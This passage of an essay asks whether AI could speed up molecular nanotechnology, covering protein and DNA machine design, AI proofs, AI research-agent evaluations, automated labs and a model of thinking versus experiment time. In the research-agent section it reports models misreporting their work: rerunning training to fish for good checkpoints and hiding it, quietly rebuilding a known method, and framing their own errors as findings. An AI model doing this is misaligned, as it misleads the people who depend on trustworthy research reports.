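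Protein designers made slow progress with approximate energy calculations. In 1997 Bassil Dahiyat and Stephen Mayo produced the first fully automated protein design. According to *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026), their program searched about 1.9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences. For the next two decades, design remained specialist work with a high failure rate.

The change came from AlphaFold, a program by the AI company DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2020 its predictions matched laboratory measurements for many proteins. Design is the reverse problem, and researchers now usually solve it with three programs. The first generates a backbone with the desired shape, the second proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into it, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold checks them. The researchers discard sequences that fail, order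 genes for the rest, and use bacteria to make the proteins.

Ai and colleagues say that these methods bypassed the folding problem instead of solving it. The programs learned from large databases which sequences go with which shapes, so they don't need to calculate how a chain folds into its shape.

Success rates in protein design depend heavily on the task. BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target, has a laboratory success rate of 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* describes the field's success rates as inconsistent. Proteins built from helices work more often than those built from flat sheets, and adding a function makes failure more likely. Designed proteins may fold wrongly or clump together, or the bacteria used to make them may not produce any.

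### Designed enzymes

An enzyme is the closest thing in biology to the working end of Drexler's arm, because it holds a reactive molecule in a set position. In *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025) built new enzymes around four amino acids that split a molecule called methodol. They copied the arrangement of these amino acids from an artificial enzyme that other researchers had improved through rounds of mutation and selection, then used software to design entirely new proteins to hold them in place.

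They ordered 36 designs and made 35. All 35 dissolved, 32 showed activity in the first test, and 29 had roughly the intended shape. The fastest converted one molecule every 28 seconds, about 5 million times faster than the reaction goes without a catalyst. All but one stayed folded above 90 °C.

However, a single well-placed amino acid could explain the full speed of 22 of the enzymes, so the other three amino acids may have contributed little. Seven enzymes were faster than one amino acid could explain. Most of the designs were therefore good proteins but mediocre enzymes, and even the best relied on chemistry that laboratory evolution had already found.

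Precision seems to be the main difficulty. In earlier projects, the designs that worked had their reactive groups within about 0.1 nanometres of their planned positions, which is also Drexler's tolerance for mechanosynthesis. Braun and colleagues measured the structures of six of their designs and found nearly atomic precision. Designers can now place reactive groups within Drexler's tolerance inside a protein's pocket, but they have not yet done so at the end of a moving protein arm.

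Researchers have made much faster enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction used as a benchmark. *Emergence of specific binding and catalysis from a designed generalist binding protein* puts the efficiency of earlier computer designs at 0 to 200 per molar per second before laboratory improvement. Kamerlin (2025), in *Harnessing Conformational Dynamics and Computational Design to Generate Novel Enzymes*, reports an efficiency of about 20,000 per molar per second, which approaches that of natural enzymes. Her group found this enzyme, which carries out around 100 reactions a second, after testing a very small number of computer-chosen variants.

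Other groups have designed enzymes for harder reactions. *Protein design and RNA design* describes new serine hydrolases, enzymes whose reaction has several steps. The designers had to check that the active site would hold its shape at each step.

Designed enzymes are still usually slower than natural ones. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* finds that design works best for thoroughly studied reactions, and Ai and colleagues say that often nobody fully understands why one design works and a closely related one fails. This is a problem for the staged route, because making a stiffer material would probably require reactions that enzyme designers have hardly studied.

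### Rotors and walkers

Moving machines are harder to design than rigid ones. Courbet, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies*, made protein rings that fit around protein axles. The two parts must attract each other strongly enough to come together, but not so strongly that they lock. One version has an axle with fivefold symmetry inside a ring with threefold symmetry, which gives the ring 15 resting positions per turn.

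All 26 ring designs were soluble, but only 6 assembled into complexes of the expected size. The three methods for designing axles succeeded in 33 to 43 percent of cases. Electron microscope images of the assemblies show the rings at various angles on their axles, as intended. The assemblies are bearings rather than motors, because only heat moves the rings, at random and in both directions.

Success rates like these are tolerable if researchers can test each part separately. If a machine needs 20 different parts and 40 percent of designs work, about 50 designs would be enough to find a working version of every part. If researchers could test only complete machines, about one in 90 million would have 20 working parts. Even then, the parts may not work together, and there is much less data on how often they do.

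Researchers have also made an artificial protein that walks. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-legged protein called Tumbleweed. Each foot binds to a different kind of site on the DNA, and only when a particular small molecule is present. The experimenters wash the walker with different pairs of these molecules in turn. At each change, one foot detaches and another binds 16 nanometres further along.

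Individual walkers took up to 11 steps. The tracked foot was on the intended site 65 percent of the time. The other 35 percent of the time it was on a site too far ahead, probably because both the DNA and the walker's joints can bend. A model based on these measurements predicts that a walker would average about 1.2 nanometres a second on a long track and take three to six steps before falling off.

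The researchers built Tumbleweed by joining existing parts, including natural bacterial proteins for its feet, because proteins that move in the right way are hard to design with current methods. They published the concept in 2009, so going from a plan to a walking molecule took 17 years, even with ready-made feet.

### Arms and motors made of DNA

DNA is easier to design with than protein because its letters pair according to simple rules. In DNA origami, a long strand of virus DNA folds into a chosen shape when short "staple" strands bind to it in particular places. Researchers mix the strands, heat them and let them cool.

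In 2018 Kopperger and colleagues used this method to build a robot arm 25 nanometres long on a square plate 55 nanometres wide. *Engineering control circuits for molecular robots using synthetic biology* explains that DNA carries an electric charge, so a computer-controlled electric field can swing the arm between fixed positions within milliseconds. The arm can carry molecules and small particles over tens of nanometres. According to *DNA-Based Molecular Machines*, it is at least 100,000 times faster than earlier DNA machines, which moved by slowly exchanging strands.

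Such an arm is fast but not stiff. Heat noticeably bends a bundle of six DNA helices, the kind used here, over a distance P of about 2 micrometres. For a much shorter rod of length L, fixed at one end, the positional uncertainty at the tip is √(L³/3P). For a 25-nanometre arm, this is about 1.6 nanometres, or 16 times Drexler's tolerance, even without counting the flexible joint at its base. *Dynamic DNA Origami Devices* describes versions up to 400 nanometres long, for which the same formula gives about 100 nanometres. Latching the arm onto short strands on the plate gives better control, but the arm can then stop only at those strands.

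Pumm and colleagues built a rotary motor with a much longer arm, about 550 nanometres. An alternating electric field turns the motor at up to 250 revolutions a minute, with a torque of up to 10 piconewton-nanometres. *A DNA origami rotary ratchet motor* says this speed and torque approach those of ATP synthase, the rotary machine that makes fuel molecules in cells. The motor can also do useful work by winding up a molecular spring.

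| Machine | Size | Speed | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial ribosome | About 20 nm across | About 20 amino acids a second | Fuel molecules in the cell |
| Tumbleweed | 16 nm steps | One solution change every 7 seconds | Changes of solution |
| DNA robot arm | 25 nm arm | Up to 25 movements a second | Electric field |
| DNA rotary motor | 550 nm arm | About 4 turns a second | Alternating electric field |
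| Drexler's proposed arm | About 100 nm long | A million operations a second | Mechanical drive |

*A tunable autonomous RNA-fueled micro-engine* notes that most artificial devices of this kind depend on outside control or can't run by themselves. A shared electric field can drive billions of arms at once, which is useful if they all do the same job. But it moves them all the same way, so it can't move a single arm back to correct a mistake.

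Some DNA machines can vary what they make. *DNA Origami Nanomachines* describes an assembly line where a DNA walker passes three stations that can each give it a gold particle. With each station either on or off, the line can make eight different products. However, it moves ready-made particles and doesn't make chemical bonds between atoms at chosen positions.

Much smaller molecules can also move cargo. titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* mentions a molecular arm, built by a British team, that picks up a small molecule on one side of a platform and puts it down on the other. In the published experiments, 79 to 85 percent of the cargo molecules reached the other side, about 2 nanometres away. titotal points out that this is not mechanosynthesis, because changes in the surrounding solution, rather than direct mechanical force, drive the arm.

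DNA structures have also copied themselves in a limited sense. In 2017, Paul Chaikin, Nadrian Seeman and colleagues reported doing this with flat pieces of DNA origami called rafts. Two joined rafts act as a template. Matching rafts attach to them, ultraviolet light links the new pair together, and warming releases it from the template. The team made more than 7 million copies in 24 cycles, so the number grew by a factor of about 1.9 per cycle. But the experimenters supplied finished rafts, and the system copied only the way they were joined.

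### Has AI unblocked the route?

Drexler thinks the obstacle to the first stage is gone. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that protein design turned out to be possible but remarkably difficult, and that AlphaFold and generative design have ended forty years of disappointing progress. He adds that "the chain of required developments remains long", from engineering systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine how fast the work goes.

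The evidence supports him on rigid proteins that hold a shape or stick to a target. It is more mixed on working machines. The Tumbleweed team avoided designing moving proteins because the available methods were not good enough.

His expectation about the later stages is harder to accept. If design is the bottleneck, a near-human AI with many fast copies could complete them quickly. But more design work would not have helped Moriarty's group image diamond, and nobody knows how many problems of this kind the later stages contain. Drexler doesn't rely much on nanotechnology here, because he thinks AI-driven progress in robotics and ordinary production would have broadly similar effects.

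titotal doubts that the first stage leads to the later ones at all, and asks why a tool would work better on "a wiggly biologically based bot" than on a computer-controlled microscope. A biological machine would also do nothing about the chemistry of the later tools, such as the tendency of two carbon-carrying tips to fuse when they meet.

The main advantage of biological machines is their number. A milligram of Tumbleweed contains more than four quadrillion walkers. If four quadrillion molecular machines each took an hour per operation and failed 99 times in 100, together they would still complete more than ten billion correct operations every second, whereas a microscope might complete one a minute.

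A large number of attempts can't make up for poor reliability over a long sequence, however. If each step failed 99 percent of the time, eight steps would leave, on average, less than one correct product from four quadrillion attempts. If each step succeeded 93 percent of the time, the rate for placing carbon pairs by microscope, 100 steps would still leave about three trillion correct products. But chemists would then have to separate these from a far larger number of faulty ones, whereas with a microscope they can check each step as they go.

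titotal's point about chemistry is harder to answer. The early machines would not need carbon-carrying tips, because they would be making some intermediate material in water. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect the products of ribosomes to help make smaller and more precise tools, which then work with stronger materials. But neither they nor Drexler's article names an intermediate material and shows, reaction by reaction, how protein machines would build the next tool from it. Until someone does, AI has unblocked the start of a route whose middle is still mostly unmapped.

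The two approaches can also work together. The microscope experiments that placed carbon on silicon used tools made by ordinary chemistry, so better molecular design could help that approach too, even without a protein arm.

### How far the protein case generalises

Protein design is a documented case of AI ending a long delay in this field. About forty years passed between Drexler's proposal and routine protein design, and most of the improvement came in the last five or so. But protein design had some unusual advantages, so this progress doesn't show that AI can do the same for the later stages.

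The greatest was the Protein Data Bank, a free public database of protein structures that opened in 1971. It held around a hundred structures when Drexler published his proposal, and AlphaFold learned from about 170,000. The database's managers have estimated that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average, which would make the training set worth about $17 billion. AlphaFold also used huge collections of natural protein sequences. These contain clues about a protein's shape, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve.

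A near-human AI in 1981 would have had almost none of this data. However fast it thought about folding, it would have had to either solve the physics or determine many structures in the laboratory. Much of the forty years was spent collecting data, and AI did not shorten that work because most of it was done before AI became useful.

Even a small move away from natural proteins takes AI beyond the data it was trained on. Ai and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the new design tools will work for proteins with non-natural amino acids, because the massive datasets behind those tools don't exist for such proteins. There is far less data on mechanosynthesis. The main recent experiments with molecular tools on silicon made only about 600 attempts in total, using a handful of tools.

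Simulation could fill part of the gap. Density functional theory calculations can generate examples on demand, and in 2025 Meta publicly released more than 100 million of them for training AI. Simulating a whole protein as it folds was too slow to do routinely, but the reaction at a tool tip involves far fewer atoms. An AI trained on these calculations could search many more tools and reactions than Freitas and Merkle's group did. But it would reproduce the method's errors and would learn nothing about dirty surfaces, jammed motors or tips of unknown shape.

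Protein designers can also test their ideas easily. They can order dozens of genes at once, and bacteria then make billions of copies of each protein, which ordinary instruments can measure. The later stages will be slower to explore unless someone finds equally convenient tests for them. An AI with a good laboratory could start by finding such tests and building the missing database of reactions. This might take much less than the fifty years that the protein database took, because most contributors to that database were studying particular proteins rather than trying to collect training data as fast as possible.

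## Tests of what present AI systems can do in research

To collect the missing data on reactions, an AI would have to choose useful experiments, notice when they go wrong and change its plans. A near-human AI could do this as well as a skilled researcher. AI systems in late 2026 are ahead of nearly everyone in some kinds of research and well behind in others.

### Mathematical proof

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the right spacing gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid. More exactly, he expected the largest possible number of pairs to grow more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every positive ε. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

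Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They explain that the grid is the simplest case of a more general construction. Its points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used a sequence of larger number systems, whose elements form regular lattices in more and more dimensions. Each lattice contains a huge number of steps that are exactly one unit long when projected onto a plane. Projecting a large enough piece of the lattice therefore gives a set of points with more unit distances than Erdős thought possible.

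In the mathematicians' version, the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as n^(1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸). Any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture, but a new manufacturing method would need a much larger advantage before anyone could use it.

The model produced the mathematical argument in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the explanation. Most of the ingredients were already known, and the main new idea was to let the number systems keep growing. Perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture was true. The argument used many prime numbers, but Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, saw after reading it that one was enough.

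Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that "the model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, thought AIs have an advantage because they can pursue difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

Software has checked the proof too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The translation assumes two older published results, which the researchers compared with the original sources by hand.

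In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. A space can match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously, which allows creases, or smoothly, which does not. The conjecture was that any smooth space matching the sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), OpenAI's six papers describe infinitely many exceptions, and the Lean proof covers one of them, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

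Here too the model built on human work. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that OpenAI gave two proofs. One follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop and uses tools that Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The Lean proof follows the other one.

These results make it more plausible that an AI could produce a checked design for a molecular machine, because designing one also involves combining known results in long, difficult arguments. But Lean rejects every false step, so the model's mistakes only waste time. Designers of molecular tools have no equivalent check. Two simulations of the same germanium tool gave conflicting results on whether it would release its carbon, and more reasoning could not have shown which was right.

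### Open-ended research

In both mathematical cases, people had already chosen a well-defined problem. Most research also requires someone to decide what to try, whether a result means anything and when to give up. Machine learning is a convenient field for testing whether an AI can make these decisions, because it can run the experiments itself on a computer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models tried to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave each of two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, but no internet access.

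On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared results after equal training time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made these results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns entirely. The laboratory equivalent would be repeating a reaction until one image looked right, then reporting that image. If AI systems reported experiments this way, people would have to check every result,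 which would cancel much of the benefit of running many copies.

Two newer models had apparently learned about the human method during training but still failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments failed. The difficulty therefore lay in carrying out a known idea as well as in finding a new one.

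This test used only one human invention, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many human teams would also fail to find a method that good with the same computing budget. The 15 percent figure compares Sol with a successful paper, so it probably understates how well Sol would do against an average project by an average researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a system that can run programs and browse the web by itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and separate credits for computing. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which is older than the models in Epoch AI's test. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other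 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed problems with their computing equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They did not get stuck on errors they could not resolve, although nine of the 11 people who answered a survey question on this had expected them to.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Their early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were poor. One agent considered six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110. The agents also asked for AI reviews of their drafts. The reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

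Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. The model failed in most of the same ways, except that it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Unlike Epoch AI, they found no significant attempt to make results look better than they were. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught each one. Poor judgement appeared in both tests, but dishonest reporting may depend on the task and the instructions.

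The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewing system never accepted the drafts either. Two projects are still too few to give a reliable success rate.

Epoch AI also tested six models on its own everyday work, using 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the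 models.

A researcher who mistakes an equipment fault for a discovery can waste months. A model made the same kind of error at the Boston College microscope when it attributed a problem to the tip. A person solved the problem by rotating the sample.

Epoch AI published a second round of tests in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would run a research project. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

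Results like these go out of date quickly. In November, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A new benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis is closer to engineering, covering 11 fields that include materials science and hardware design. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scores only 12 percent overall, though they designed the test to be hard for the best models.

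### Laboratory work

An AI without robots could still direct people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, both with internet access and one also with access to the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on five tasks, including measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy.

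The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The researchers' 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did somewhat better on more detailed measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the DNA task, however, the models often recommended the wrong sequences or ingredients. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because beginners learn more about handling cells by watching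 someone do it.

The trial is weak evidence about a nanotechnology project because such a project would hire experienced technicians who already know how to handle the equipment. The AI would mostly need to tell them what to make and how to interpret the results. The models tested are also more than a year old. But an AI that only gives advice depends on what a person notices and reports, and beginners often don't know which details matter.

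Automated laboratories avoid this problem by letting software run the equipment. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to find a better catalyst for making hydrogen with light. It used earlier results to choose each new batch, and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. The robot used ordinary laboratory instruments and moved between them much as a person would.

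Solid materials take longer, because a furnace has to heat the powders for hours. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. In 2023 its team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds, in which different elements share the same positions at random instead of forming the predicted orderly pattern. The A-Lab team defended the project as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do.

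The robots had mixed and heated the powders as planned, and the dispute was about how software identified the products from X-ray measurements. Microscopists have a similar problem because a convincing image can appear to show a bond that isn't there. A laboratory that makes 20 products a day and misidentifies many of them would add errors to a reaction database faster than people could correct them.

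Automation can also increase the amount of data each experiment provides. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University ran chemicals through a narrow channel, continuously changing the mixture and measuring it as often as every half second. This produced at least ten times as much data as waiting for each mixture to finish reacting before measuring it.

The largest example involving a language model came in early 2026, when OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make protein more cheaply outside living cells, using ribosomes and other machinery extracted from bacteria. The model designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and reduced the cost by about 40 percent. People still had to prepare materials and improve some of the procedures. The result applies to one protein and one production system, but it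 shows that a language model can use experimental results at a scale no individual chemist could manage.

These laboratories had a clear quantity to improve, standard equipment, and reactions that robots could run in batches. An early stage of the protein route could have all three. For example, an AI could search for a protein that makes a mineral grow in a chosen shape. Building with a scanning probe microscope has so far had none of them, apart from a few automated tasks such as preparing the tip. All the recent experiments with molecular tools on silicon total about 600 attempts, roughly as many experiments as the Liverpool robot could run in a week.

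### Why accurate simulation is expensive

A good enough simulation could replace many of these experiments. Electrons are hard to simulate because they repel one another, so the motion of each one depends on all the others. Density functional theory avoids most of this difficulty by calculating only how densely electrons fill each region of space. It uses an approximate formula, called the functional, to account for the complicated ways electrons affect one another.

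More accurate methods calculate those effects directly. Chemists' usual standard, a form of coupled cluster theory, accounts for electrons acting together in pairs and groups of three. Its computing time grows roughly as the seventh power of the system's size, compared with roughly the cube for ordinary density functional calculations.

| Increase in system size | Increase in cost at the third power | Increase in cost at the seventh power |
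|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 128 times |
| 5 times | 125 times | 78,125 times |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 million times |

If ten atoms take one minute by either method, a hundred would take about 17 hours when computing time grows as the third power of the number of atoms, and about 19 years when it grows as the seventh. A million times as much computing power would handle 100 times as many atoms in the same time at the third power, but only about seven times as many at the seventh.

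Better algorithms can help more than extra computers. Distant electrons have little effect on one another, so chemists can do coupled cluster calculations on large molecules with much less computation. These shortcuts work best when every bond is intact and become less reliable when bonds are partly broken, as in the middle of a reaction.

A person who runs a molecular nanotechnology company argued in an online discussion that accurate simulation takes so much computation that neither a human nor a machine could avoid years of laboratory work. Methods that need less computation can have errors larger than the energy differences that determine a reaction's outcome, and experimenters have few measurements to correct them with. Another participant replied that an AI might find simpler patterns that people have missed, since decades without a solution don't prove that none exists. Both points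 are reasonable, but a new pattern would still need testing against real reactions.

The first speaker was more optimistic about mechanical design. If parts are large and stiff and move slowly, no bonds break or form, so a designer can treat bonds as springs, which takes much less computation. An AI could design gears and housings this way long before it could reliably predict what happens at a tool tip.

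### What machine learning has changed

Machine learning has made simulation faster and, separately, more accurate. A machine-learned force field is a program that learns from many quantum calculations how the forces on atoms depend on their positions. It can predict those forces thousands of times faster than density functional theory. At 10,000 times the speed, a simulation that used to take a month takes about four minutes. The computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, because the program usually calculates the force on each atom from only its near neighbours.

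A fast force field would have helped Freitas and Merkle's group, whose 2004 study simulated the germanium tool only five times. They could have run the simulation thousands of times and measured the failure rate precisely. But if the force field gets the strength of a bond wrong, every run repeats the error, and more runs won't correct it.

Other researchers use machine learning to improve the functional itself. In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented one called Skala, trained on a large set of highly accurate calculations. It predicted the energy needed to break small molecules into separate atoms with a typical error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (0.043 electronvolts), which chemists call "chemical accuracy". It needed roughly as much computing as a simple density functional calculation.

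At room temperature, an error of that size in an energy barrier changes the predicted reaction rate about fivefold. Simple predictions about the carbon-placing tool on silicon went wrong because the two competing bonds differed by only 0.061 electronvolts, which is not much larger than this error. Even with chemical accuracy, a designer could not confidently predict from the bond energies alone which bond would break.

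Designers can reduce this problem by choosing reactions with large safety margins. An error rate of one in 10¹⁵ requires an energy gap of only about 35 kT, so a designer who insists on a calculated gap of 45 kT can tolerate an error of about 6 kilocalories per mole in the calculation. Such margins may make many tools predictable enough with existing methods, but they protect only against the wrong reactions that the designer has thought to calculate.

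Mechanically forced reactions are hard to model with machine learning because a moving tool pushes atoms into arrangements they seldom reach by themselves. Bowen Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that several widely used machine-learned force fields predict forces that are too weak in high-energy arrangements, including those at surfaces and defects. The force fields were trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions. In mechanosynthesis, this error could make a bond appear easier to break than it is.

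A small amount of extra data corrected much of the error in that study, so an AI could probably improve a force field by adding calculations of stretched and half-broken bonds. Those calculations would have to be accurate, and standard density functional methods often describe breaking bonds poorly. The active part of a tool may contain only a few dozen atoms, which makes it possible to use methods that need more computation for selected arrangements.

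The experiments on silicon provide a good test. Researchers could give a new force field the structures of the tool and the surface, but not the results, and use it to predict which bond breaks and how often the placement fails. They could then repeat this with redesigned tools. If the predictions were right for ten unfamiliar tools, they would have good reason to trust the method on an eleventh of the same kind. Success with ordinary molecules or resting crystals would be much weaker evidence.

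### Which parts of a nanotechnology programme remain untested

The present results are most relevant to work that an AI can do on a computer and check easily, such as writing simulation software, searching through large numbers of rigid parts, and finding contradictions in a proposed design. An AI that can disprove a major conjecture and manage hundreds of computing experiments would be extremely useful for such work.

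The evidence that AI systems can choose a research direction well is much less favourable. Moriarty's group abandoned diamond when it could not image the surface, but the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept refining projects that the agents' own reviews had rejected. An AI with this weakness could spend years improving diamond tools that nobody could position accurately on the surface.

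None of these tests lasted anywhere near as long as a nanotechnology programme, and none required an AI to invent a new kind of instrument. The recent progress in placing carbon depended on such an invention, the inverted microscope. A useful test would give an AI a microscope, a year and the problem as it stood before that work, provided the AI had never read about the solution.

A near-human AI would, by definition, not have the weaknesses in judgement that these tests found, but its abilities would probably still be uneven. If progress continues in the same pattern, the first AI to match a good researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments will already be far better at mathematics, programming and searching the literature. It would still have to wait for furnaces and microscopes, as human researchers do.

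## Models of research time when thinking is fast and experiments are slow

Epoch AI asks how much sooner nanotechnology could arrive with many AIs that match human abilities and work at human speed, and what would change if they worked a hundred times faster. A simple model roughly estimates the effect of speed by dividing research into thinking, which a fast AI finishes sooner, and experiments, which may take as long as before.

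### The basic model

Suppose human researchers would need A years of thinking and B years of experiments to develop molecular nanotechnology. If an AI thinks s times faster and runs experiments e times faster, the total time T is:

T = A/s + B/e

Suppose a project would take people 60 years, half of it thinking and half experiment. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the thinking in 0.3 years, but the experiments still take 30, so the total is 30.3 years. If it also runs the experiments ten times faster, the total falls to 3.3 years. To finish in one year, it would have to run the experiments about 43 times faster than people do.

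If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster but experiments do not speed up, the project still takes 30 years. Going from 100 times faster to 10,000 times faster saves less than four months. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a program, and the rest limits how fast the whole program can run.

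Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this limit exists. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast.

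The result depends heavily on how the 60 years divide. The table assumes an AI that thinks 100 times faster than people.

| Share of human time spent thinking | Total with unchanged experiments | Total with experiments ten times faster | Experiment speed-up needed to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.1 years | 5.5 years | 57 times |
| 50% | 30.3 years | 3.3 years | 43 times |
| 90% | 6.5 years | 1.1 years | 13 times |
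| 99% | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.5 times |

Nobody has measured how research time in nanotechnology divides between thinking and experiments. Two people who agree that humans would need 60 years, and who agree about the AI, could still give estimates that differ by a factor of 45 because they assume different splits.

A 43-fold gain in experiments could come from several smaller gains. If an AI needed 3.5 times fewer experiments, finished each one 3.5 times sooner and ran 3.5 times as many at once, the gains would multiply to 43. Running more at once helps only when the experiments don't depend on one another's results.

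The model also applies the same speedup to all thinking, which makes its estimate too short. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* says that high-quality quantum chemistry simulations can take days or weeks, even on supercomputers. A faster mind doesn't shorten that wait. If 6 of the 30 thinking years were spent waiting for simulations, the 3.3-year project would take 9.2 years. More computers would help where the simulations can run in parallel. One reader of the essay thought that a patient AI could easily tolerate delays of weeks or months.

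### How much thinking fits into a week

The case for short development times starts with what a fast mind could do between experiments. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected that a week sounds short only to a human. A 2 GHz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations in a week, one after another. A neuron firing 200 times a second would need about 190,000 years to fire that many times.

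Counting operations exaggerates how much faster machines think than people, because one operation is a tiny part of a thought. A language model that writes 100 words a second on 2 GHz chips uses 20 million clock cycles per word. People read about four words a second, so by this crude measure the model thinks about 25 times as fast as a person. The supplement, If Anyone Builds It, predicts that superintelligent machines on existing hardware will think at least 10,000 times faster than people.

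Yudkowsky emphasised serial operations because extra workers can't replace them. He also argued that one scientist who has read every paper in a field and can connect their contents directly is much more useful than a thousand who have divided the reading among them. This could matter for nanotechnology, where a good tool may depend on one fact from surface physics and another from organic chemistry. A near-human AI might have this advantage even if its judgement were no better than a person's.

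In the basic model, whether an AI thinks 100 or 10,000 times faster than a human barely affects how long the research takes. But the model doesn't count what the AI could do with the extra thinking. If each experiment takes a week, the slower AI has the equivalent of almost two years to think about each result before the next one arrives, and the faster AI has 192 years.

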